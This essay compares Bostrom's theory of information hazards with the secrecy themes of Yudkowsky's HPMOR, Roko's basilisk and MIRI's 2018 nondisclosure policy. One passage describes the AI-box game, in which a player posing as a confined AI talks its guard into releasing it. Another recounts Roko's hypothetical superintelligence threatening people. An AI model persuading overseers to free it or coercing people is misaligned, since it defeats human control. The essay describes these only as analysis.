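Harry has no general term for the dangers he keeps quiet about, but Bostrom was calling them information hazards shortly before Yudkowsky began the novel. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) applies the term to risks from true information that might spread as well as from true information that already has.

Under Bostrom's definition, an unpublished notebook can be an information hazard. He leaves out lies and mistakes because he thinks many of the ways they do harm are obvious. The definition doesn't weigh the harm against any good the information might do.

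### Bostrom's types and his caution

One way Bostrom sorts information hazards is by the form in which the information travels. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea can be dangerous even without the details, because a competent physicist who hears that a fission bomb is possible can work them out. Pointing to dangerous material that is already public creates an attention hazard, because an enemy with countless ways to do harm learns which ones his victims fear most. Three subtler forms are a bad example that people copy, an act that reveals something about the person who does it (a signaling hazard), and a vivid description that stirs up feelings a dry one would not.

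Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm they do. Some strengthen an opponent, as when spies obtain the blueprints of a new weapon. Others make the person who knows something a target, which he calls a knowing-too-much hazard. For example, two doctors refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife, and a court later had them executed, supposedly for something else.

True information can also damage a society. People in an honest country behave honestly partly because they expect others to, so convincing evidence of corruption could produce more corruption. True information can mislead, too, when it combines with a false belief. Bostrom imagines Bob, who does whatever his scripture commands and doesn't know that it commands him to drink sea water. Accurately telling Bob what the scripture says would harm him.

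Information can hurt someone who would have been happier without it. A dying woman whose son has just been killed in a distant war may die in peace if the news doesn't reach her in time. Bostrom's grandfather used to spoil recorded football matches for Bostrom's father by hinting at the score. Development hazards are at the other end of the scale. They arise when progress in a field gives people new powers to do harm, regardless of who their enemies are. Bostrom's examples include nuclear physics, biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

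Bostrom's list of information hazards includes harms as minor as a spoiled football score and as serious as human extinction, so it can't be used to decide what to hide. He meant it as a catalogue and did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are. He thinks the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information may be so large that people still gather and share too little of it. When a response is necessary, people have alternatives to secrecy. They can put less effort into discovering something, present it in a better way, or release more information when the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth.

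Bostrom also distrusts those who ask for secrecy. He writes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that access to secrets was the main source of many insiders' power. Bostrom ends by describing two attitudes without choosing between them. Scholars could give up their unquestioning commitment to the pursuit of truth and ask which fields deserve support, or they could defend free inquiry and accept the harm it may do. He suggests that the best reason for the second attitude may itself be an information hazard, since convenient exceptions could weaken the habit of telling the truth.

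### The novel's secrets by type

Quirrell's main example, the atomic bomb, is also one of Bostrom's. Bostrom treats the idea that fission could power a bomb as an idea hazard, the blueprints as a data hazard, and the underlying physics as a development hazard. He shares some of Quirrell's impatience with the physicists. He calls their lack of scruple perhaps excusable at the time, though he notes that Szilard had seen the danger by 1933, and he thinks the same carelessness today would probably be culpable. But Quirrell's rule depends on who learns a secret, and none of Bostrom's types, which classify information and its effects, describes a secret that is safe with clever, disciplined people but dangerous with everyone else.

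The Interdict of Merlin is a safeguard against data hazards. It does nothing about idea hazards, because anyone can still read that a wizard once raised a castle.

Partial Transfiguration fits the theory of information hazards well. It is an enemy hazard until Voldemort's defeat, and the danger lies in the idea rather than the method. When antimatter is considered, it is also a development hazard, and that danger continues after his defeat.

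The Patronus secret is much harder to classify. It falls under Bostrom's definition, since a true fact harms the witch who learns it. The closest type is probably the de-biasing hazard, where information removes a useful error, such as inflated self-confidence. A witch who casts the ordinary charm benefits from not knowing what she is fighting. But she hasn't made an error, and being less biased would not make her safer. Bostrom's neuropsychological hazard, which covers harms that arise from peculiarities of the human brain, is also close, but the harm to the witch has little to do with her state of mind. She might be calm about death and still lose the charm. None of Bostrom's types accounts for the fact that the same secret lets a few people destroy Dementors.

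Dumbledore's prophecies fit Bostrom's account of information hazards worst. Bostrom mentions self-fulfilling prophecies, but he means shared expectations, such as drivers keeping to the right because they believe others will. Voldemort acted alone on the prophecy he heard. Hearing it was a hazard to Harry's parents and also to Voldemort, because it led him to disaster.

Chapter 23 contains a less obvious case. Draco's new knowledge about heredity gives nobody a weapon, but he sees at once that he can no longer become a Death Eater and can't tell his father why. At eleven, he knows too much, in Bostrom's sense. Harry tries to comfort him with the line "What's true is already so, owning up to it doesn't make it worse". In January, however, Harry discovers a truth about Dementors that does make things worse for those who own up to it. Yudkowsky had already joked about this theme in the epigraph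 to Chapter 20, "That which can be destroyed by the Rowling should be", which parodies a maxim he was fond of quoting, "That which can be destroyed by the truth should be". Quirrell's speech about seals that nobody should breach comes a few pages later.

Bostrom's types also apply to secrets about conduct. He points out that a wanted man faces an information hazard, from his own point of view, if someone might report where he is. But if the police would be right to arrest him, nobody else should count this as a risk. Harry's silence about the prison break protects Quirrell from this kind of hazard.

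### Which came first

An earlier version of Bostrom's paper was public by December 2009, before Yudkowsky published Quirrell's speech, so the novel did not anticipate the theory. The paper is usually dated to 2011, after the speech appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Yudkowsky runs his first AI-box experiments and keeps the transcripts private |
| March 2008 | He publishes the essay "To Spread Science, Keep It Secret" |
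| By 22 December 2009 | Bostrom's draft of "Information Hazards" is online |
| 28 February 2010 | Yudkowsky begins publishing the novel |
| Around late spring 2010 | Chapter 20 (Quirrell's speech) and chapter 23 (the Interdict) appear |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky deletes Roko's post from LessWrong |
| 2011 | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* publishes Bostrom's paper |

The date for chapters 20 and 23 is an estimate. Yudkowsky wrote 63 chapters in about nine months, and at that average pace these two would have gone up around the end of May. His pace varied, so although chapter 23 probably came before the deletion, this is not certain.

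In an AI-box experiment, two people converse by text. One plays an AI confined to a computer and tries to persuade the other, who plays its guard, to let it out. Alignment researchers still play the game occasionally, according to the essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*. Yudkowsky played the AI in 2002, and his first two guards both released him. The rules allowed the players to reveal only the outcome. This kept sceptics from reading the winning argument and announcing that it would never have worked on them. It did not protect a dangerous technique, since nobody could have built a weapon from the transcripts.

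The 2008 essay gives a different reason for secrecy. Yudkowsky observed that people value what is hard to obtain and neglect science because it is freely available in libraries. He suggested, perhaps only half seriously, that more people would study science if it were hidden behind initiations like those of an ancient mystery cult. In stories from the same year he invented a secret order of Bayesian reasoners. Harry's question in chapter 20 about whether the physicists would have had passwords and masks comes from this line of thought, as does the Bayesian Conspiracy he founds with Draco. The chapter 20 scene therefore combines two motives for secrecy, since Quirrell wants to hide knowledge because it kills people and Harry is attracted by the ritual.

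The 2009 draft of Bostrom's *Information Hazards*, which the Internet Archive saved ten weeks before the novel began, already contains the definition of an information hazard, the six forms of transmission, and the categories of enemy hazard and knowing-too-much hazard. It opens with a line from Ecclesiastes about knowledge increasing sorrow, which Bostrom dropped from the published version. LessWrong readers heard of the paper early, through a notice on the site headed *Information Hazards* that described it as "recently posted". It is not known whether Yudkowsky had read the draft when he wrote chapter 20, but he and Bostrom knew each other's work. Yudkowsky contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky's 2008 writing on bias and on the danger of advanced AI.

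The novel therefore can't have anticipated Bostrom's theory, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was the first to worry about dangerous knowledge. Szilard proposed in 1935 that dangerous physics be shared only among trusted colleagues, and Bostrom notes that forbidden knowledge is a common theme in literature and myth. The novel did come eight years before MIRI's policy of keeping most results internal. It's fair to say that Yudkowsky anticipated the policy in fiction, but only in the sense that he had thought about similar problems and published his thoughts earlier, which is unsurprising since he helped found the institute. The order of events doesn't show that the book led to the policy.

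### Whether the novel shaped anyone's rules

Direct testimony would be the easiest way to settle whether the novel influenced secrecy in AI safety, but none has come to light. For example, someone who wrote a nondisclosure policy might have named the novel as an inspiration, or a forum post might have recommended the Interdict as a model for AI research.

There is evidence of a more general influence. Emmett Shear was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, and 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear Was Minor Character in HPMOR* collected his remarks about the novel. Shear had followed it in instalments, reread it in 2022, and said that his name appears in it as a "birthday gift". He also accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument about AI and put the chance of doom between 5 and 50 per cent. So at least one person who has run a leading AI company knew the novel well.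 But none of this concerns secrecy, and Shear could have learned the argument about AI from Yudkowsky's essays.

Readers who discussed the Interdict seem to have been interested in it mainly as plot. In the LessWrong thread *[HPMOR related]*, they try to work out how Riddle learned about horcruxes from a book, rather than whether laboratories should adopt similar restrictions. Reader surveys might have picked up subtler effects. The *'HP:MoR surveys' directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website has charts of how reviews accumulated, which show the novel's popularity but not whether anyone's views on publishing changed.

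The absence of testimony is limited evidence against influence, because the novel might well have affected the rules without leaving a trace. Organizations rarely cite novels in their policies, and a research institute that wanted to be taken seriously would have had good reason not to cite Harry Potter fan fiction. People also forget where they picked up an attitude.

A common source still explains the resemblance better. Yudkowsky was withholding transcripts and writing about secret orders of scientists before he began the novel. Afterwards he returned to the subject in stories about dath ilan, an imaginary civilization more sensible than ours. A passage in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* describes guardians called Keepers, who learn that the universe is more dangerous than people had hoped. The highest Keeper secretly tells the nine leading legislators, and together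 they call a closed assembly of 324 representatives and propose controls, slowdowns and halts on several technologies. The Keepers resemble Merlin, except that they take their proposals to a legislature. Since Yudkowsky returned to the subject in essays, games and two fictional worlds, he probably brought the same concern to his institute, which could have learned his views without the novel.

The two explanations predict different things about people whose only contact with Yudkowsky was the book. If the novel had an effect of its own, some of them should have become more willing to hold back research after reading it. Nobody appears to have checked whether they did. The novel did bring readers to LessWrong and to the institute, and some of them may have arrived already used to the idea that a good person keeps dangerous secrets. This seems plausible, but it would mean only that the book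 made secrecy rules easier to accept, not that it inspired them.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), written with fellow Oxford philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, Bostrom returned to the problem of who decides. The paper considers a group in which any member, acting alone, can do something that affects everybody. Publishing a discovery is a good example, because one paper is enough to make it public.

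Suppose that ten researchers independently know something that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each thinks carefully about whether to publish, but has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that someone releases it. With twenty researchers that chance is 64 per cent, and with fifty it is 92 per cent. This can happen without anyone being reckless or selfish, because the outcome depends on whoever most underestimates the danger.

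A simple model can produce the 5 per cent figure. Let *V* be the true value of publishing, and let each researcher's estimate be *V* plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. A researcher publishes if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is 1.64 standard deviations below zero, each researcher has a 5 per cent chance of publishing wrongly.

The model also shows how a stricter threshold for publishing would reduce the risk. If each of the ten publishes only when the estimate is at least 0.9 standard deviations above zero, the individual chance of a mistake falls to about half a per cent, and the chance that anyone publishes falls back to 5 per cent. If the discovery is beneficial, with a true value 1.64 standard deviations above zero, each researcher now publishes it 76 per cent of the time instead of 95, but at least one of the ten almost certainly will. A lone discoverer who used the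 same threshold would wrongly withhold it about a quarter of the time. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how many other people know the secret, which a person who holds it often can't find out.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Researchers who trained together and read the same blogs tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may behave more like two or three independent ones. This lowers the chance of a wrong release but also makes asking a colleague less useful.

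Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position lean towards the group's judgement by talking it over, giving weight to the fact that others have held back, or accepting something like a vote. The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an action. If ten reviewers can each veto a harmless paper, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly seeing a danger in it, the paper has about a 40 per cent chance of never appearing. Requiring unanimity before publication therefore lowers the risk of publishing a dangerous paper but raises the risk of suppressing a harmless one.

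The Interdict of Merlin removes the unilateralist's curse from publication. Ten witches could each wrongly decide to print a catastrophic spell, and no reader would learn it. Their private estimates don't matter, because Merlin set the threshold for everyone. They can still teach the spell in person. If each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of teaching it to a murderer, there is again a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will, though the spell would reach one pupil rather than every library. But Merlin himself acted unilaterally. If several wizards in history had the power to impose such a ban, the one most alarmed by magic would have been the most likely to do it.

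Harry has no such protection. He decides to keep the Patronus secret on his own judgment, in the middle of a conversation. He is cautious, so he doesn't trigger the curse himself, but his silence helps only if everyone else who discovers the secret also keeps it. If Gryffindor, Ravenclaw and seven others had discovered it before him, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of telling the world, there would have been a 37 per cent chance that it was already public.

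Harry comes nearer to the remedy with the discovery about heredity. In HPMOR's chapter 23, when Draco asks whether he will tell anyone else, Harry answers, "Not without consulting you first". That promise brings in a second opinion from someone unlikely to make the same errors. But Harry alone has ruled out telling Draco's father, because "He's not a scientist!", and he extracted Draco's promise of silence before Draco knew what he would have to hide.

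### Objections to information-hazard norms

People in the AI safety community now use "infohazard" casually, and a common complaint is that the word has lost its meaning. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* tries to correct misconceptions about the term among people who care about reducing existential risk. Contributors to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, describe an infohazard as true information that could harm people if known. This is a change from Bostrom, for whom the hazard is the risk that information poses, which may be tiny and well worth taking, rather than the information itself. When people call a piece of knowledge "an infohazard", as if it were a substance, locking it up seems natural. The wiki's contributors do add that excessive controls carry their own risks.

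In the LessWrong post *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Tamsin Leake argues that basically all ideas about AI are potentially "exfohazardous", meaning dangerous because of what other people do with them. Leake reasons that building any superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, and that many more people with much more money are attempting the former, so an idea that could help with either will mostly help people build an unaligned one. Leake adds that it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will help.

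The defenders' best reply to the complaint is to replace the vague word with precise ones, by asking anyone who wants to withhold a result which harm they expect, to whom, and how likely it is. Leake's argument can be made without the label, because it is a claim about who has more people and resources. But it implies that nearly every idea is hazardous. The concept would then no longer separate the few ideas that need protection from the rest, and alignment researchers would have to do without each other's work. How much they would lose depends on whether they are making progress that others could use.

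Another objection is that secrecy stops people from correcting errors. A researcher who hides an idea because it is dangerous never hears that it is wrong, or that other groups already have it. Some critics within the alignment community add that secrecy flatters those who practice it by encouraging them to think that one brilliant person's insight could decide the future, when scientific progress usually takes many people. In 1939, several physicists arrived at the idea of a chain reaction within days, which partly supports this criticism. In the novel, Harry's theory of magical inheritance needed more critics, since only Draco could check it.

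Defenders of secrecy can answer that more than one person can share a secret. Dumbledore and McGonagall tested partial Transfiguration thoroughly without telling anyone else. But a small group corrects fewer mistakes than a large one, and its members are likely to agree with each other already. The defenders' answer is strongest for ideas that are easy to test, such as whether a ball turns to glass, and much weaker for theories about what a future machine might do.

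MadHatter (2023), in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, goes further and claims that nothing can be very dangerous if everybody knows how it works. When a commenter on LessWrong asked for an argument, MadHatter answered that every process has a slowest step, which governments can regulate. This describes nuclear weapons reasonably well, because a group that understands the physics still has to obtain uranium or plutonium. It is less reassuring about biology, where Bostrom had already pointed out that the genomes of smallpox and Ebola were public and machines for making DNA were getting cheaper. And in the novel, a wizard who learned enough physics could make antimatter from a speck of his own wand, with no step slow enough for the magical government to regulate.

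### The post that LessWrong deleted

The last common objection is that hiding something advertises it. Bostrom himself writes that an enemy who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

An example appeared on LessWrong in July 2010, when a user called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible, and would therefore have wanted people to build it sooner. Roko suggested that such a machine might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped build it. The threat could influence only people who had heard of it, so reading the post was supposed to put the reader at risk. Yudkowsky angrily rebuked Roko in capital letters, deleted the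 post and banned the subject from the site for about five years.

The ban failed badly at hiding the idea, which became known as Roko's basilisk and which newspapers and websites have retold ever since. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* introduces it as a thought experiment that readers might regret reading about, and mentions the ban in the same sentence, though it describes the ban as brief. If Yudkowsky had left the post alone, it would probably have drawn some sceptical comments and been forgotten. He should have foreseen this, since he had argued in a 2008 essay that people want what somebody is hiding from them.

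In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He had been shocked that someone would immediately publish an idea they believed would harm its readers, and he accepted that his outburst had been a mistake. His objection to Roko's conduct is fair, because if Roko believed the argument, posting it was cruel whether or not the argument was sound.

Still, the argument almost certainly fails. A machine that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before it was built, so the threat works only under unusual decision theories, and even then only if people give in to it. By Bostrom's definition, a false argument isn't an information hazard. The closest type is the one that harms Bob, who combines a true report with a mistaken belief. Bostrom's advice for some cases of that kind is to provide more information. Yudkowsky's ban did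 the opposite, making it harder for anxious readers to find rebuttals on the site where they had first met the idea. It also gave the argument undeserved credibility, because the site's best-known AI safety writer seemed to be afraid of it.

One case can't show that concealment usually backfires. Successful suppressions don't become famous, so anyone counting examples will find *Spycatcher* and Roko's post but miss the papers that Breit's committee quietly held back. Yudkowsky also made a backlash more likely by deleting a post that people had already read and drawing attention to the deletion. Dumbledore's handling of partial Transfiguration drew no attention because nobody outside the circle knew there was a secret.

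The Interdict of Merlin can reveal which spells are dangerous. Suppose a wizard finds a great predecessor's legible notes and can't understand them however hard he tries. If Yudkowsky's account of the ban's scope is right, the wizard has learned that the spell could lead to a catastrophe, and he knows to look for the predecessor's surviving pupils.

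## MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy of 2018

In November 2018 MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

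Researchers usually publish a result unless they have a reason not to, but under this rule MIRI's researchers need a reason to publish. Nobody has to show that a result is dangerous before withholding it, so even a harmless one stays private unless someone decides to release it.

Soares only wanted to explain how he was thinking about the policy, and didn't claim that his reasons would lead any rational person to adopt it.

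### The research MIRI wanted to keep private

Soares described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been, and couldn't have said what happens when someone subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation. At twenty he could think about it clearly, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He believed nobody yet had such clear concepts for aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen goal.

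MIRI had started a new line of research in 2017, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, that involved writing software as well as proving theorems. The three wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training AI systems, in which a computer gradually adjusts a program's internal numbers to improve its answers. Soares thought systems trained this way would be too opaque to align, meaning that no one could make them reliably pursue the goals people intend. He hoped to find a method that people could understand from the start. He described the work only in outline and said MIRI wouldn't be sharing the technical details anytime soon.

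### Soares's reasons

Soares worried that alignment research might also advance capabilities, that is, help people build more powerful AI systems whether or not they were safe. He used two examples from mathematics to explain when this would happen.

One is interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number. For the square root of 2, it might store 1.414 and 1.415. The user then knows how large the error can be, but the calculation doesn't get any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, the institute should share them as widely as possible, since they would make AI safer without making it more powerful.

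The other is probability theory. Nobody can sort photographs of cats using probability theory alone, but the developers of machine learning depended on it. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, other researchers might use them to build powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. Bostrom would call this a development hazard. Soares thought either case was possible and nobody could tell in advance which it would be. He therefore favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time, because people can take years to see where an idea leads.

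He admitted that the danger would be smaller if powerful AI was close, since other researchers would then have little time to use MIRI's ideas. But his colleagues disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that would be safe only if powerful AI arrived soon.

Soares also argued that fear of publishing was making his researchers think less well. They knew that an idea about alignment might help capabilities, so they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. MIRI had tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone understood that no idea could be shared outside without a long and irritating procedure. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and that their discussions ranged more widely. This is weak evidence, because a quiet retreat with colleagues might have the same effect without secrecy.

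Under the new rule, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues before judging its risks. They had to judge the risks only if they wanted to share the idea outside MIRI. Soares found this useful even when fears about an idea turned out to be "paranoid or silly".

In the LessWrong discussion of *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a commenter called Davidmanheim agreed that it is burdensome to keep what one thinks about separate from what one can discuss. The commenter recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent some attacks, in case they give an attacker ideas.

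Soares also argued that outsiders would gain little from MIRI's early results. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's discoveries about electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could likewise wait until MIRI understood its own ideas better.

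Writing for outsiders also takes time and attention. Soares observed that scientists have often done early work alone or in isolated places, and that company founders often find it useful to work in secret at first. He didn't consider this a major reason for the policy by itself, but in the LessWrong discussion Ben Pace thought it made the policy sensible. Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who believed that three years of working alone had taught him to trust his own questions.

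Of MIRI's reasons for secrecy, only the worry about capabilities concerns harm to the public. Working in private helps mainly because researchers have that worry, but the arguments about early results and concentration would apply even if MIRI's ideas could never hurt anyone.

### Earlier cases of caution

MIRI was already cautious about publishing before 2018. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a member of its board and president of the Center for Applied Rationality, who said the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A LessWrong contributor later reported that MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose it. Critch then presented it at a public conference in *Logical induction progress in AI alignment*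 (2016).

According to Salamon, MIRI did something similar with timeless decision theory. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including in a copy of the agent or in someone else's prediction of what it will do.

Salamon mentions these checks because they look absurd to outsiders. She points out that logical induction involved only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering, and she considers timeless decision theory an even more extreme example. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using either kind of work. The checks seem to have been unnecessary in both cases, though MIRI couldn't have known this for certain beforehand.

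According to an annual review of AI safety charities from December 2018, the institute had also decided in 2010, around the time the novel began, not to publish something for similar reasons. The review added that the institute had never released the material and had perhaps forgotten about it.

### What Soares expected the policy to cost

Soares listed five ways in which secrecy would make MIRI's work harder, and expected the costs to be substantial:

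- Hiring would be harder, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with possible recruits.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's ideas.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism and fewer ideas from visitors and other institutions.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and cause social difficulties.

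He hoped to offset some of the first drawback through workshops and active recruitment, and wasn't very worried about the second. He thought MIRI would probably have to accept the others in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting such a policy in earlier years, but it now had more money and considered outreach less important. He still expected the policy to speed up research considerably overall.

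Hiring and funding held up better than he feared. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to add about ten researchers in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February. MIRI (2018) had announced the policy in the same newsletter as its annual fundraiser, so it was asking donors for money while telling them they would see less of its work. In 2020 it still received about $6.4 million, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation.

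The harm to researchers elsewhere is harder to measure. In the LessWrong discussion, TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does, thought the policy might be beneficial but dreaded spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares hadn't considered future recruits. A student who might join MIRI in five years would want to start thinking along the right lines now, and could learn even from rough notes. Hobson suggested putting these notes online once researchers were confident the notes were safe.

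### The policy compared with the novel

Near the end of the same post, Soares recommends the novel, along with Yudkowsky's essays and a few workshops, to readers who find MIRI's outlook strange and want to get used to it. He doesn't connect the novel with the nondisclosure policy.

The rule most resembles Dumbledore's handling of partial Transfiguration. Like Dumbledore, Soares wanted to delay release and leave the choice open. He expected the institute to be better able to judge later what to release and to whom. But he acknowledged that delay gives other people less time to build on a discovery and may lead them to waste effort making it again. Dumbledore didn't have to worry about this, because nobody else at Hogwarts was working on partial Transfiguration. He could also check within about an hour that the technique was safe for Harry, whereas Soares feared consequences that might appear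 only after five or ten years.

Soares was less restrictive than Quirrell, who would keep a great secret from anyone unable to discover it themselves. Soares expected that useful findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI. Until then, MIRI might share some with other closed research groups, or with groups that had a commitment to the common good and a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system will fail until there is good reason to think it won't. Voldemort would pass Quirrell's test but fail this one because he has no commitment to the common good. MIRI would still have to judge which groups were really committed, and a dishonest group would try to appear so.

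Soares knew that MIRI would lose criticism by keeping its research private, but he thought his researchers would gain more from working undisturbed. In the novel, Harry's secrecy also deprives his theory of heredity of critics, but neither he nor Dumbledore hides a discovery in order to concentrate or work faster.

One defence of MIRI's silence is closer to Dumbledore's wish to keep an advantage over Voldemort. A LessWrong reader who gave MIRI five dollars said they gathered that much of its work was too dangerous to describe. The reply was that not "a lot" of it was, and that MIRI held some ideas back so that projects trying to build safe AI could gain a long-term lead over the others, which they could never do if they shared everything that wasn't yet dangerous. This argument justifies hiding even harmless results if a competitor might find them useful.

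The rule is also much weaker than the Interdict of Merlin, because it binds only MIRI. It reduces the chance that one overconfident researcher there will release something harmful (the unilateralist's curse), but another group that makes the same discovery can still publish it.

### What happened to the secret research

By December 2019, MIRI felt that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the institute was scaling the research back and looking for other approaches.

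Soares couldn't say whether it had failed because MIRI carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He said progress was too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Some colleagues left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved on to different experiments. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

By then the rule also covered most of MIRI's other research, but the institute still published some of it. In 2020 it released Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

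The institute then spent two years looking for better plans, while supporting some of its older research on a smaller scale and writing up its general views about the danger from AI. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a strategy update that ranked policy and public communication above research. He wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed. He also described candid communication about the institute's views on AI as a good default, but he didn't say whether its research was still secret by default.

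Later that year MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of how agents reason and make decisions. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said it had produced a great deal of good research. Outsiders can check at least part of his judgement, because the team began its work before the policy and published much of it, but they can't do the same for the project that Soares said had largely failed.

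### Whether secrecy slowed the work

Soares had expected secrecy to make research faster, and two years later he complained that the research was going too slowly. He may still have been right, because the work might have gone even more slowly in public. But some people who did research under the policy think it held them back.

Abram Demski, who worked on Agent Foundations until the team closed, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He thought secrecy had slowed research significantly because researchers got less feedback, though some colleagues believed otherwise. He also found it hard to see how secret work would ever do any good. People at MIRI assumed that something would happen if they found a sufficiently good idea, but he never understood what. He still believed that researchers should keep some work secret, chiefly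 work on dangerous capabilities.

A researcher from another MIRI project makes a more specific complaint in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. The team kept its work from other alignment researchers because it feared that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through them to OpenAI and speed up progress on capabilities there. The researcher came to think that the team had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more. When the team did talk to Buck Shlegeris, who had helped MIRI recruit in 2018, he pointed out enough problems that the researcher would have left the project sooner had they known of them.

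Soares had foreseen the loss of feedback, and a defender of the policy could reply that MIRI's public research hadn't brought much feedback either. A LessWrong contributor who supported the institute argued that most academics had never been interested in its work. A few outsiders, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, did engage with it, but they mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. On this view, MIRI gave up only a few sceptical conversations. But Shlegeris's criticism shows that even one such conversation could have saved a researcher months or more of work on the wrong project.

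Secrecy also prevents other people from learning from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, in some areas, nobody really knows what MIRI has tried or why it didn't work. Publishing a failed approach isn't always safer than publishing a successful one. Many people at MIRI still thought that parts of the theory might be right, and a method that is useless for making AI safe could still help make it more powerful. MIRI could have described the failure in general terms without revealing the method, but Soares's explanation in 2020 was too general to help another researcher avoid the same mistakes.

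### Donors who couldn't see the work

The charity reviewer who mentioned the 2010 case found the new policy "very awkward to deal with". The reviewer judged charities by comparing their published papers with their budgets, and wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions. The exceptions included a substantial introduction to its Agent Foundations research, so the description is a little harsh.

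The reviewer thought that donors would attract charlatans if they funded anyone who claimed to be doing important secret work, but would encourage honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas if they refused. MIRI might have good reason to keep its work secret, but it might also have failed to produce anything publishable, or its staff might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets.

An invented example shows how much information donors lose. Suppose a donor thinks an institute is equally likely to be productive or unproductive. Without secrecy, a productive institute has an 80 per cent chance of publishing something impressive each year, and an unproductive one has a 20 per cent chance. After three years without an impressive publication, the donor should put the chance that the institute is productive at below 2 per cent. If secrecy reduces the yearly chances to 10 and 5 per cent,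 the donor should still put it at about 46 per cent after three such years. The secretive institute therefore keeps its reputation even if it is doing badly.

The reviewer suggested letting major donors read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. This could work if those donors knew enough to judge it and were willing to report disappointing results. Smaller donors would still have to trust them. The reviewer said that if such an arrangement already existed, MIRI had not disclosed it.

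The LessWrong contributor who defended MIRI didn't think deception was likely. MIRI had earlier delayed releasing logical induction, a real result, so its later silence fitted an established habit. Soares had also reported that, under the new arrangements, MIRI had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is to find conditions under which an AI system that can modify itself will preserve important properties such as safety. But he had promised a paper on the solution only "soon" or "eventually", and it still hadn't appeared about a year later, so readers had to take this claim on trust too. Demski was still describing tiling as his main research programme in 2024, so much of the wider problem evidently remained open.

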